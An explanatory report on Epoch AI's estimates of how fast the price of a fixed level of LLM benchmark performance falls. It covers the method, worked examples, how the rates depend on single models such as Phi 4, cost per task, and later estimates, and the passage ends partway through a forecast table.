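# Epoch AI's estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of LLM performance falls

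## What Epoch AI measured and how

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies train these models, run them in data centres and charge customers for each use. Engineers call running a trained model *inference*, and the inference price is what the customer pays for it.

In 2025 Ben Cottier, Ben Snodin, David Owen and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, published *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks*. They measured how fast the price of a fixed level of LLM performance had been falling, and found rates from 9× to 900× per year, with a median of 50×. A rate of 50× per year means that the price is divided by 50 each year, so something that costs a dollar today would cost two cents a year from now.

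### Tokens, prices and scores

Providers bill by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or a part of a longer one. They quote prices per million tokens, and they charge less for reading than for writing. OpenAI, for example, charges $10 per million for the tokens that a customer sends to its model GPT-6 Astra (the input) and $50 per million for the tokens that the model writes back (the output). Summarising a 3,000-token article in 1,000 tokens therefore costs three cents for the reading and five for the writing. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol, at $2 and $10, would do the same job for 1.6 cents, if it used the same number of tokens. (There is also a reduced rate for cached input, which is text the provider has kept from an earlier request.)

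A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Developers and outside testers run many models on the same benchmark, so the scores can be used to compare the models' quality. The comparison is rough because a score measures only what the questions test, and a buyer may care about speed, tone or reliability instead.

### Why a list price says little

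The price of leading AI models changed little between late 2023 and late 2026, although the newer models can do a great deal that the older ones could not. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's best model of late 2023, launched at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to *Prices Tumble*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, costs $8 and $40. Appenzeller (2024) noticed the same pattern over an earlier period in *Welcome to LLMflation*. OpenAI's o1, its leading model in November 2024, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch three years before.

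Following one model through time does not help much either. Providers seldom cut the price of an existing model by a lot. They release a new one that is as good and cheaper, and customers move over. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, put a number on this with some 21,000 posted prices. When Zhu compared each model only with itself, which is how statistical agencies treat software, prices fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. A quality-adjusted price index, which corrects for changes in the quality of what is on sale, fell by 0.73 log points, or about 52%. So most of the decline disappears if one watches the price tags on individual models. (Even 52% a year is only about 2× per year, far below anything in Epoch AI's range. Zhu's index follows prices across the whole market, while the 2025 study follows the cheapest model that is good enough.)

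The solution is to hold the score fixed and let the model vary. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, defines this formally in a review of capability metrics. Let s(x) be the score a model reaches when someone spends x on running it, and let s̄ be the target score. The metric is the smallest x for which s(x) reaches s̄. It has no finite value for a model that can't reach the target no matter how much someone spends.

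That describes one model. To get a market price, take the minimum over all the models on offer:

P(t) = the lowest price p among models released by date t whose score s is at least s̄

This is the *fixed-performance price*, and the target s̄ is the *performance threshold*. P(t) falls in steps over time and cannot rise, because a cheap model stays in the comparison even if its provider later withdraws it or charges more.

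Appenzeller took a similar approach earlier, in a post published by the investment firm a16z in November 2024, and found that the price of a fixed score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, was falling by about 10× per year.

### The procedure

Epoch AI extended the exercise to six benchmarks and to many more models. Five of the six are question sets:

- MMLU, for general knowledge
- GPQA Diamond, for PhD-level science
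- MATH-500, for mathematics problems
- MATH level 5, for harder mathematics problems
- HumanEval, for writing code

In the sixth benchmark, Chatbot Arena, people pick the better of two chatbots' replies rather than scoring them against an answer key. The site turns those votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

Most of the scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. Epoch AI used its own test results for MATH level 5, and for GPQA Diamond where Artificial Analysis had no score. It filled the remaining gaps with scores from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, or scores reported by the models' developers.

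The team also took prices from Artificial Analysis, except those for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which came from its own records. Those older models account for 9 of the 36 distinct observations in the published trends. When a provider changed the price of an existing model, the team entered the model again at the new price, with the date of the change as its "release" date. GPT-3 therefore appears twice, at $60 in November 2021 and at $20 in September 2022. Some providers charge more for very long inputs, and in those cases the study used the price for the shortest inputs.

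Each model then needed a single price, and it has at least two. Epoch AI followed Artificial Analysis in weighting input to output 3:1:

p = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

For GPT-4 Turbo, this gives (3 × $10 + $30) / 4 = $15, which matches the published table. The weights amount to an assumption that a typical customer sends three tokens for every one they receive. Appenzeller took the plain average of the input and output prices, which would have given $20 for GPT-4 Turbo. The choice of weights affects the price level more than the rate of decline, because if a model's input and output prices both halve, its average price halves under any weights.

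Epoch AI used the developer's own price where the developer sold access to a model, and otherwise the median price across hosts. Only OpenAI and its partners can host GPT-4, but anyone with the hardware can host an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that the most expensive host of a given model often charged ten times as much as the cheapest. Epoch AI's rule is cautious because its "lowest price" is the lowest across models, and a customer who compared hosts of an open-weight model could have paid less.

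Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. These models use many more tokens per question, so their price per token is a poor measure of the cost of an answer.

With one price and one score per model, the rest is mechanical:

1. **Choose the thresholds.** Go through the models on a benchmark in order of release. Whenever one beats all its predecessors, its score becomes a performance threshold. On GPQA Diamond this gave 33% (GPT-4), 50% (GPT-4 Turbo), 53% (GPT-4o) and 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).
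2. **Pick out the price records.** For each threshold, go through the models by date again. Keep a model if it scores at or above the threshold and costs less than every earlier model that did. The model that set the threshold is the first record.
3. **Fit a line.** Regress the logarithm of the record prices on their dates. If the slope is b per year in natural logarithms, the annual reduction factor is e^(−b).
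4. **Drop the short series.** Discard any threshold with fewer than four price records.

Because of the logarithm in step 3, Epoch AI's model has the price falling by a constant factor each year instead of a constant number of dollars. Epoch AI preferred this model because it had a much lower Bayesian Information Criterion, a standard measure that favours close fit and penalises extra parameters. A constant dollar decline also seems unworkable for long, since a price that dropped from $37.50 to $15 in eight months and kept losing dollars at that pace would be below zero within another six months.

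Step 4 always excludes the most recent advances, because too few cheaper models have matched them yet. For example, a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the best GPQA Diamond score in the data to 61% in September 2024, but by early 2025 there were too few cheaper successors to make up four records, so the study has no separate trend for that level.

### A worked example: GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond

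GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a score of 33% in the study. Six models in turn had the lowest price among those scoring at least 33%.

| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
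| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

Many other models reached 33% but are not in the table because they did not set a record low price. Claude 3 Opus came out on the same day as Claude 3 Haiku but cost $30, far above the record. Llama 3 70B cost $0.89 in April 2024, which would have been a record two months earlier. The table also doesn't account for how far a model exceeds the threshold, so Phi 4, which scores 53%, counts only as reaching 33%.

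A least-squares line through the natural logarithms of the six prices has a slope of about −3.75 per year. The fitted price therefore falls by a factor of about 42 each year (e^3.75), which is the "40x" that Epoch AI gives as its lead example.

The two end points alone give a slower rate of decline. The price fell from $37.50 to $0.12 in 640 days, a 312-fold drop. At a constant rate, that is 312^(365/640), or about 26× per year.

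The 42× and 26× rates differ because the price fell unevenly. It declined slowly for most of a year, dropped from $6.00 to $0.13 in 74 days in the spring of 2024, and then fell by only one cent over seven months. A straight line has to be steep to pass near that sudden drop. It starts at $53, well above GPT-4's price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's, so the price falls more than 650-fold along the line, compared with 312-fold in reality. Someone who bought this level of performance in March 2023 and again in December 2024 would have seen the price fall at the 26× rate. The 42× rate summarizes all six records and gives Mistral Large, which held the record for a week, the same weight as Gemini 1.5 Flash, which held it for seven months.

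With so few points, each one strongly affects the estimated rate. If the series had ended in May 2024, before Phi 4 lowered the price by a cent, the same regression would have given a decline of about 75× per year.

The starting score is less certain than it looks in the table. Nobody had run the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, so Epoch AI assumed that it would match the June 2023 version, which had performed similarly on many other benchmarks. The assumption is reasonable, but 33% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and the standard error on Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores is around three percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku scored exactly 33%, so if the older GPT-4 had really scored 34%, Haiku's fifty-cent record would drop out of the series.

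### The headline results

The published table contains 21 trends of this kind, between two and five for each benchmark. The slowest, at about 9× per year, include the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's 68% on MMLU, which fell from $2.00 in March 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024. The fastest, at about 900× per year, is the price of matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in only seven months, between May and December 2024. Epoch AI warned that the steepest declines were all recent and might not last.

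The median of Epoch AI's 21 trends is a price decline of 50× per year, for GPT-4 Turbo's score of 50% on GPQA Diamond. A refit of the published prices puts that trend at about 47× per year. In the refit, seven trends are below 20× per year, six are between 20× and 150×, and eight are above 150×. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a later Epoch AI paper, gives a much lower estimate of 13× per year, based on the cost of answering a question instead of the price of a token.

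## How reliable the range of 9× to 900× is

9× and 900× are the slowest and fastest of Epoch AI's 21 trends. Each trend is a separate estimate for one score on one benchmark, so the range is not a margin of error around a single rate. Each estimate also has its own margin of error, which the range does not include.

The standard regression formula gives a 90% confidence interval of about 5× to 18× per year for the slowest trend and about 6× to 130,000× per year for the fastest. These intervals are approximate because the formula assumes independent errors, and successive record prices are not independent. The slow estimate is therefore fairly informative, but the fast one is compatible with almost any rapid decline, including the 9× per year estimated for the slowest trend. These intervals and the other recalculations below use Epoch AI's published prices but are not Epoch AI's own figures.

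### The slow end

The slowest trend is the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's 71% on HumanEval, the coding benchmark. It has six price records:

- $3.25 in June 2023
- $0.75 in November 2023
- $0.50 in March 2024
- $0.26 in June 2024
- $0.13 in July 2024
- $0.12 in December 2024

The fitted line gives a price drop of 9.3× per year. The end points alone, a 27-fold drop in 18 months, give 9.0× per year. The two figures are close because the price fell fairly evenly.

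The trends for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU (9.3×) and in Chatbot Arena (9.6×) are almost as slow. They share several models with the HumanEval trend, so they don't confirm it independently. Still, the low end of the range looks reliable because three different tests give nearly the same rate for the same level of performance.

### The fast end depends on Phi 4

The fastest trend is the price of matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond. Eight models in the data reached that score:

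| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Price record? | Record if Phi 4 is left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 24 September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 | Yes | Yes |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | $6.00 | No | No |
| 20 November 2024 | GPT-4o (new version) | $4.38 | No | No |
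| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | Yes | – |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | $0.48 | No | Yes |
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 | No | Yes |

A line through the four records falls at about 880× per year, which Epoch AI rounds to 900×. The observed drop was 62-fold over seven months, and the annual figure extends that pace to a full year. Most of the drop came at the end, when Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, cost one-eighteenth as much as Gemini 1.5 Pro.

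If Phi 4 is left out, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash become price records, while the new versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are still too expensive to be records. The line is then fitted to five records over nearly nine months, and the estimated rate of price decline drops from 880× to about 150× per year.

This is a fair test because Phi 4 scored exactly 53%, the minimum for the threshold, and one percentage point less would have kept it out of the series. Prices also fall much more slowly at the neighbouring thresholds on the same benchmark, by about 47× at 50% and about 240× at 56%. There is no obvious economic reason why the price of a 53% score should fall so much faster than the price of a score three points lower or higher.

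The top of the range depends on one model, Phi 4, which is the last price record in nine of the 21 trends. These include the three fastest, at 880×, 710× and 710×, which all track the price of matching GPT-4o on science or mathematics questions. Without Phi 4, two trends have fewer than the required four records, and the other 19 run from 9× to about 285×. The median changes much less, from 47× to 37×.

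Phi 4 also may not have matched GPT-4o's performance overall. It beat GPT-4o on both mathematics benchmarks and tied with it on GPQA Diamond, but it scored below the original GPT-4 on MMLU, and its Chatbot Arena rating was below GPT-4 Turbo's. Someone who wanted a cheap model for science questions could have switched to it in December 2024, but a general assistant as good as GPT-4o would have cost more.

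Other research supports the broad pattern that prices fall faster at higher levels of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores and found that prices fell by 31× per year in the highest group and 1.7× in the lowest. They measured the cost of running the whole benchmark, so their rates are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. They also found no good fit for scores between 40% and 60%, the band that contains Epoch AI's 900× trend.

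### What a line through price records hides

Each record-low price is lower than the last, so a line through the records slopes downwards even if prices in general aren't falling. If each new model's price were drawn at random from the same list, for example, some would still be lower than all the earlier ones.

Chance can't explain most of the decline, though. In 2023 only two models in the data matched GPT-4's Chatbot Arena rating, and both cost at least $15. By the end of 2024, ten models with that rating cost less than $1.

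The more serious problem is that each trend line stops at the last record, so later months without a cheaper model don't affect the rate. For the fastest trend, the first and last records alone give a fall of about 1,160× per year. The last record is Phi 4, at $0.12, and that was still the lowest price 54 days later, when Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model in the data, came out. Measuring up to that day lowers the rate to about 280× per year. The same change lowers the slowest trend's rate from 9.0× to 7.4× per year.

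A single fitted line can also hide a long pause in a series. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell by only a cent during one seven-month period, while the fitted line fell about ninefold.

One alternative is to record the lowest price every month, whether or not it has changed. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, used this method to give each period the same weight. But monthly sampling can raise the estimated rate. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, it gives about 77× per year, compared with 42× when only record lows are used. The added points fall on the flat stretches before and after the sharp drop of spring 2024, which makes the fitted line steeper. For a series like this, the total drop from start to finish is a better guide than any fitted line.

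### Did the decline speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's fastest trends all began after January 2024. To see whether prices in general had started falling faster, the team left out the price records from before that date and refitted the lines. The median rate rose from 50× to 200× per year. Rates also rose overall at performance levels that models had reached before 2024, so the team concluded that price drops had recently accelerated across performance levels and benchmarks.

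A recalculation gives nearly the same median, about 195× per year, but the 19 trends that still have four records each cover less than a year. Their rates run from 3× to 32,000× per year. The highest is for GPT-4 Turbo's level in Chatbot Arena, where the price fell 58-fold in a little over four months. Of the 14 trends for levels that models had reached before 2024, ten now show a faster price decline and four a slower one. For example, the decline in the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU slowed from 12× to 3× per year.

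The prices look more like a sudden drop than a lasting change in how fast they fall. Two small models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in July, set price records in 12 of the 21 trends, often at a small fraction of the previous price. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, another LessWrong post, found that price trends around May 2024 did not look linear and suggested cheap open models had pushed down the prices of later proprietary ones. Gundlach and colleagues also suspected competition, because proprietary models in the 40% to 60% band suddenly became cheaper while open-weight models did not. Epoch AI thought lower profit margins might explain some of the decline but found no clear evidence of this. If margins did shrink in 2024, that helped cut prices that year, but a provider can't keep giving up the same profit every year.

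Newer data show how much an estimate from a short window can depend on one or two months. Zhu's quality-adjusted index first showed a decline of 0.73 log points a year, but the November 2026 revision puts it at 0.51, or about 40% a year. The difference comes from August 2026, which Zhu dropped because its prices came from a different source. Two of the remaining 18 monthly changes account for half of the total decline, and starting one month later would lower the rate to 0.43. Epoch AI's 200× is probably a fair description of how quickly prices fell in 2024, but it is weak evidence that they would keep falling that fast.

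### Noise, contamination and missing information

To measure the noise in benchmark scores, Epoch AI compared 33 of its own GPQA Diamond results with those from Artificial Analysis. The scores differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points in either direction. Epoch AI said a gap of this size was to be expected, given the standard error of its scores and the slightly different prompts that the two organisations use. Neither set of scores was consistently higher, and the average difference was only 0.1 points when positive and negative differences were allowed to cancel.

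That is reassuring about bias, but the thresholds at 50%, 53% and 56% are only three points apart, so a repeat test could easily move a model across one. The method also picks the cheapest model that passes. As more cheap models come out with scores near the threshold, one is more likely to pass by luck, which makes the price appear to fall faster than it does. Luck can also make the price appear to fall more slowly, when the model that sets the threshold gets an unusually high score that is harder for later models to match.

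Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training, is harder to rule out. Epoch AI acknowledged that developers may accidentally train on benchmark questions or use their knowledge of a benchmark to guide training, and that the second practice seemed to have become more common since 2024. The measured price declines also became faster in that period, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from small models that had become better at the tests than at other work.

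In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI wrote that the 2025 analysis was probably "unusually vulnerable to benchmark climbing/contamination". It also noted that distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

Zhu tested how much suspect benchmarks can affect a price index. Six of the ten main benchmarks in Zhu's measure of quality showed signs of possible contamination. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated price decline by more than half under two of three statistical treatments. Under the third, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance. The result doesn't carry over directly to Epoch AI's trends, because Zhu's index depends on how far apart the models' scores are, while Epoch AI's method depends only on which models pass a threshold.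 It does show that an estimated rate of price decline can be unreliable even when the ranking based on the same scores looks trustworthy.

The data may also leave out some cheap models. Epoch AI thought this unlikely to change the trends much, because the cheapest model at a given level of performance tends to be well known. This argument is reasonable for the median but weaker for the fastest trends, where a single model can change the rate sixfold.

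Some of the dates are also wrong. Google released Gemini 1.0 Pro in December 2023, but the data dates it to August 2024. With the earlier date and the same $0.75 price, it would have set a record low price for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond. Correcting this date changes the rate only from 42× to 40×.

Finally, benchmark scores leave out speed and some capabilities, as Epoch AI acknowledged. If a cheaper model matches an older one's score but is slower or less capable in other ways, part of the lower price reflects a worse product. If it is faster or more capable, the measured price decline understates the improvement. The scores alone can't show which is more common.

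## Price per token and cost per task

Epoch AI's rates of 9× to 900× measure how fast the price per token falls. The cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens the model uses to produce it.

Two hypothetical models, A and B, have the same benchmark score. Model A charges $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, which costs one cent. Model B comes out a year later and charges $2 per million, but it uses 10,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer, which costs two cents. Although the price per token is 80% lower, a customer who switches to B pays twice as much per question.

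Zou (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on 12 sets of tasks and compared their total costs with their list prices. In 32% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more across all the tasks, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens. A single model's cost is also hard to predict, because the amount of reasoning varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when Zou repeated a question.

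Epoch AI checked in 2025 whether token use distorted its results. For six of its trends, it compared the price per token with the cost of running the benchmark. The two fell at similar rates. The largest gap, 200× versus 400× per year, was small compared with the differences between trends.

The check left the question open for reasoning models, because the study had excluded them. In a 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier, the study's lead author, pointed out that reasoning models perform better the more one spends on running them. One model can therefore have several scores at several costs, depending on how long it reasons.

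### The cost of running a whole benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models and calculated the cost of running the whole benchmark. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used in Epoch AI's tests by the price per token. The prices came from Artificial Analysis pages saved in the Internet Archive and covered April 2024 to November 2025. Where several companies hosted a model, the team used the lowest price.

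They did this for three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software). GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified the least, with 21 prices for 19 models. For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

log(C) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(S) + β₂ × t + ε

Here C is the cost of running the benchmark on a given model at time t, S is the model's score, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The logit, ln(S / (1 − S)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 68%. β₁ measures how much the cost rises with the score. β₂ measures how fast the cost changes over time for models with the same score, and the annual reduction factor is e^(−β₂).

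The main results leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. The remaining models are labeled "best-value" in the table.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | 90% interval | All models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.8× | 2.1× to 6.8× |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 7.0× | 3.7× to 13.2× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32.2× | 1.6× | 0.4× to 6.9× |

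A factor below 1 means the cost rose. The SWE-bench Verified estimate for best-value models is based on only 13 data points, and its interval ranges from a yearly cost increase of almost half to a yearly 32-fold decrease. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether software repair got cheaper.

The best-value rates may be somewhat too high. A later model enters that sample only if it is cheaper or better than earlier ones, so some decline is inevitable. Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute the slower decline among all models to many developers aiming at speed or at skills these benchmarks don't test. Both effects are probably present.

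A bigger limitation is that the equation has a single β₂, and so a single rate of cost decline for every score. In the team's own breakdown of GPQA Diamond, however, costs fell far faster in the highest score band than in the lowest, so the 5.3× is an average of very different rates.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons their rates are much lower than Epoch AI's: they count the tokens, their data start later and miss a possibly unusual early period, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The later start is the least convincing reason, because Epoch AI's median rate rose when it left out records from before 2024. The number of models matters more, at least for the top of Epoch AI's range, which depends on Phi 4 alone. Counting tokens must also matter once the data include reasoning models, but it doesn't always produce a low rate, as some of the coding results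 below show.

### The cost of a correct answer

A wrong answer costs as much to produce as a right one. Erol, El, Suzgun and colleagues proposed a measure in 2025 that takes this into account, the *cost-of-pass*. METR gives the definition in its review of capability metrics:

v = C / R

C is the cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. The result is the expected cost of getting a correct answer by trying again until one comes. Suppose that Model A from the earlier example is right 40% of the time and Model B 90%. A correct answer then costs 2.5 cents from A and 2.2 cents from B, so B is the better buy even though each attempt costs twice as much. (This only works if the customer can recognise a correct answer. Otherwise they don't know when to stop.)

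Erol and colleagues also allow for hiring a human expert when that is cheaper. A problem that no model can solve then costs what the expert charges instead of an infinite amount.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost-of-pass fell by 24.5× per year on MATH-500 but by 3.2× per year on AIME 2024, which is the harder test. Prices fell faster at higher score bands within GPQA Diamond, but these results suggest that the pattern may not hold from one benchmark to another.

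Declines are much faster in some coding data. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, gets the result and tries again. The cost of reaching a given score on it halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a fall of about 65× per year. These are costs per task, so they already include any extra tokens.

The 65× figure is a compromise between two ways of fitting the line. Ordinary regression, which treats the dates as exact and the costs as noisy, gives 33× per year. Treating the costs as exact and the dates as noisy gives 146×. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with a shorter history, the same two methods give 31× and about 3,200×.

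The end points are again more informative. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task on WeirdML, and Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for about $0.0014 per task at mid-2025 prices. That is a 429-fold drop in two years, or about 21× per year. This is still well above the 5.3× for GPQA Diamond, but it is for one score on one benchmark.

None of these figures include the cost of checking the work. METR says expenditure should ideally cover everything, including any experiments a task requires. If checking an answer takes $5 worth of an expert's time, cutting the model's cost from 30 cents to almost nothing reduces the total by less than 6%.

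### Epoch AI's later estimates

In February 2026, Denain wrote in an Epoch AI footnote that the 2025 study "isn't ideal evidence" for how fast the cost of a given capability falls. Denain mentioned the reasoning models missing from the study, as well as tasks "where longer outputs provide genuine value". Denain put the trend at "very roughly" 5× to 10× per year.

The main example came from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% at high reasoning effort. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens at low reasoning effort. The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, or about 5× per year.

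In this example, token use fell by a factor of 8.6 but cost fell by a factor of only 3, so GPT-5.2's tokens must have been almost three times as expensive. A study of token prices alone would have found that this level of mathematical performance had become more expensive. Token prices therefore overstate the decline in cost per task when new models write more, and understate it when they write less. Developers sometimes train models to write less. Denain notes that Anthropic substantially shortened its model's reasoning between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

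One example can't establish a trend, and Denain promised a more rigorous analysis. Roodman and Bye published it in September 2026, reporting that the cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% per quarter, or 13× per year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind their article, dates this trend from 2023. The work covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score and date, Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach that score, across models, reasoning settings and token limits. This deals with the problem that a reasoning model has many possible costs.

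The decline was slower for game-based puzzles (7× to 10× per year) and faster for mathematics (16× to 19×). The mathematics figures are higher than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 11.7× for OTIS Mock AIME, but they fall within that estimate's interval, which reaches 25.9×.

Roodman and Bye's lead example is a much steeper price drop than their average. An o3 model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 per question. They report this as a 725-fold drop, which is about 80× per year.

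One reason for the difference is that costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 75× per year at first and 4.7× per year two years later. This probably also explains part of the spread in the older results. Epoch AI's 900× trend covers only the first seven months after GPT-4o set the threshold, while its 9× trends follow the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo for about a year and a half. Models had already reached the scores in Gundlach and colleagues' lowest band before the study's data begin. The apparent difference between high and low performance levels may therefore partly reflect how recently models first reached each level.

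### Why Zhu's index falls so slowly

Zhu's revised quality-adjusted index falls by about 1.7× per year. With other statistical methods and benchmarks, the rate is between 1.4× and 2.4×. These figures are far below 13× because Zhu measured something different.

Zhu combined the scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability estimate θ for each model, and then fitted

log(p) = α + β × θ + δ + ε

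where p is the price per token and δ has a separate value for each month. The index follows δ, which is the change in price after allowing for capability. This looks much like Gundlach and colleagues' equation. But p is a token price instead of a benchmark cost, and the data include every model on sale with a known score and price, whether or not it is good value.

Suppose ten equally capable models each cost $10, and an eleventh is released at $1. Roodman and Bye would record a tenfold drop in the lowest price, since a customer can now buy that capability for $1. Zhu's index would fall by only about 19%, in line with the geometric mean price, because the other ten prices haven't changed.

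The gap between the two approaches is just as wide for earlier years. Zhu cites an index from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. That is 2.4× per year, over almost the same months in which Epoch AI found a median of 50×. (The OECD's index also covers other kinds of AI model.)

An index that counts every listing equally also doesn't reflect what people buy. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu weighted prices by the number of tokens customers had used. The weighted prices fell about 21× per year, compared with 7× for the same models without weights. Both estimates have wide intervals, and all the usage data came from one marketplace, OpenRouter, but the result suggests that prices fell faster for the more heavily used models.

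Averaging isn't the whole explanation. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price, which fell by about 1.6× per year up to July 2026 among models above the median capability of January 2025. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell by 2.3× per year, though that figure ranges from 1.2× to 4.3× depending on the method of estimating capability.

Two things probably explain much of the remaining gap. Zhu's period begins after the large price cuts of 2024, which left less room for further cuts. A newer model can also make an answer cheaper by using fewer tokens, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath, and token prices don't reflect that saving.

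The obvious test would be to repeat Zhu's analysis with costs per task. In the first version of the paper, from August 2026, Zhu did so and concluded that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use had grown faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew that conclusion in November. The revised paper has three estimates of the annual change in the price per task, each for a different set of months:

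- a rise of 0.31 log points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45
- a rise of 0.79, with an interval from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 1.75
- a fall of 0.48, with an interval from a fall of 1.45 to a rise of 0.62

The data are too limited to show even whether the price rose or fell. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. The sample also includes only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a score in Epoch AI's data. As Zhu says, the sample can't test the 13× estimate. So the withdrawn result is no longer evidence against a rapid fall in the cost of a task, but the revised result doesn't support such a fall either.

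### Can one number describe the change?

Every rate in this section measures how much cheaper a given score has become. METR points out that a single rate fully describes a new model only if the model is cheaper by the same factor at every score. There is some reason to think that new models instead make the most difference at high levels of spending, where they reach scores that an older model could hardly have reached at any price.

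An invented example shows the difficulty:

| Score | Cost with the old model | Cost with the new model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1 | $0.50 | 2× |
| 50% | $10 | $1 | 10× |
| 60% | Out of reach | $10 | No finite number |

The measured saving would be modest if a study fixed the score at 40% and large if it fixed the score at 50%. Neither figure would reflect that 60% had become possible, which may well be the main reason to buy the new model.

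The evidence on real models is mixed. METR quotes a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, which found that the gains from one generation to the next came "mainly from greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency". Folkerts and colleagues, who tested models on multi-step cyberattacks the same year, thought newer models had probably improved in both ways, using fewer tokens for the early steps and getting further. If McFadyen and colleagues' finding holds more widely, even an accurate 13× figure leaves out much of what a new model adds, because a fall in price can only be measured for scores that some model has already reached.

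## What the trend can and cannot forecast

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) makes the usual forecast from falling prices, that any existing capability "will soon be available for very cheap" if the trends hold up. The forecast assumes that prices will keep falling at the measured rate, that a cheaper model with the same benchmark score can do the same work, and that price is what keeps people from using AI more.

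Epoch AI's Denain supposes that the first AI able to perfectly reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to do the job. If the price fell 10× per year, the top of Denain's range, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The table shows how many years the price would take to fall to $50, a thousandfold drop, at other rates. The number of years is ln(1,000) divided by the ln of the annual reduction factor.

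| Annual reduction factor | Close to the estimate for | Price after two years | Time to reach $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Token prices across the whole market (Zhu) | $12,500 | 10 years |
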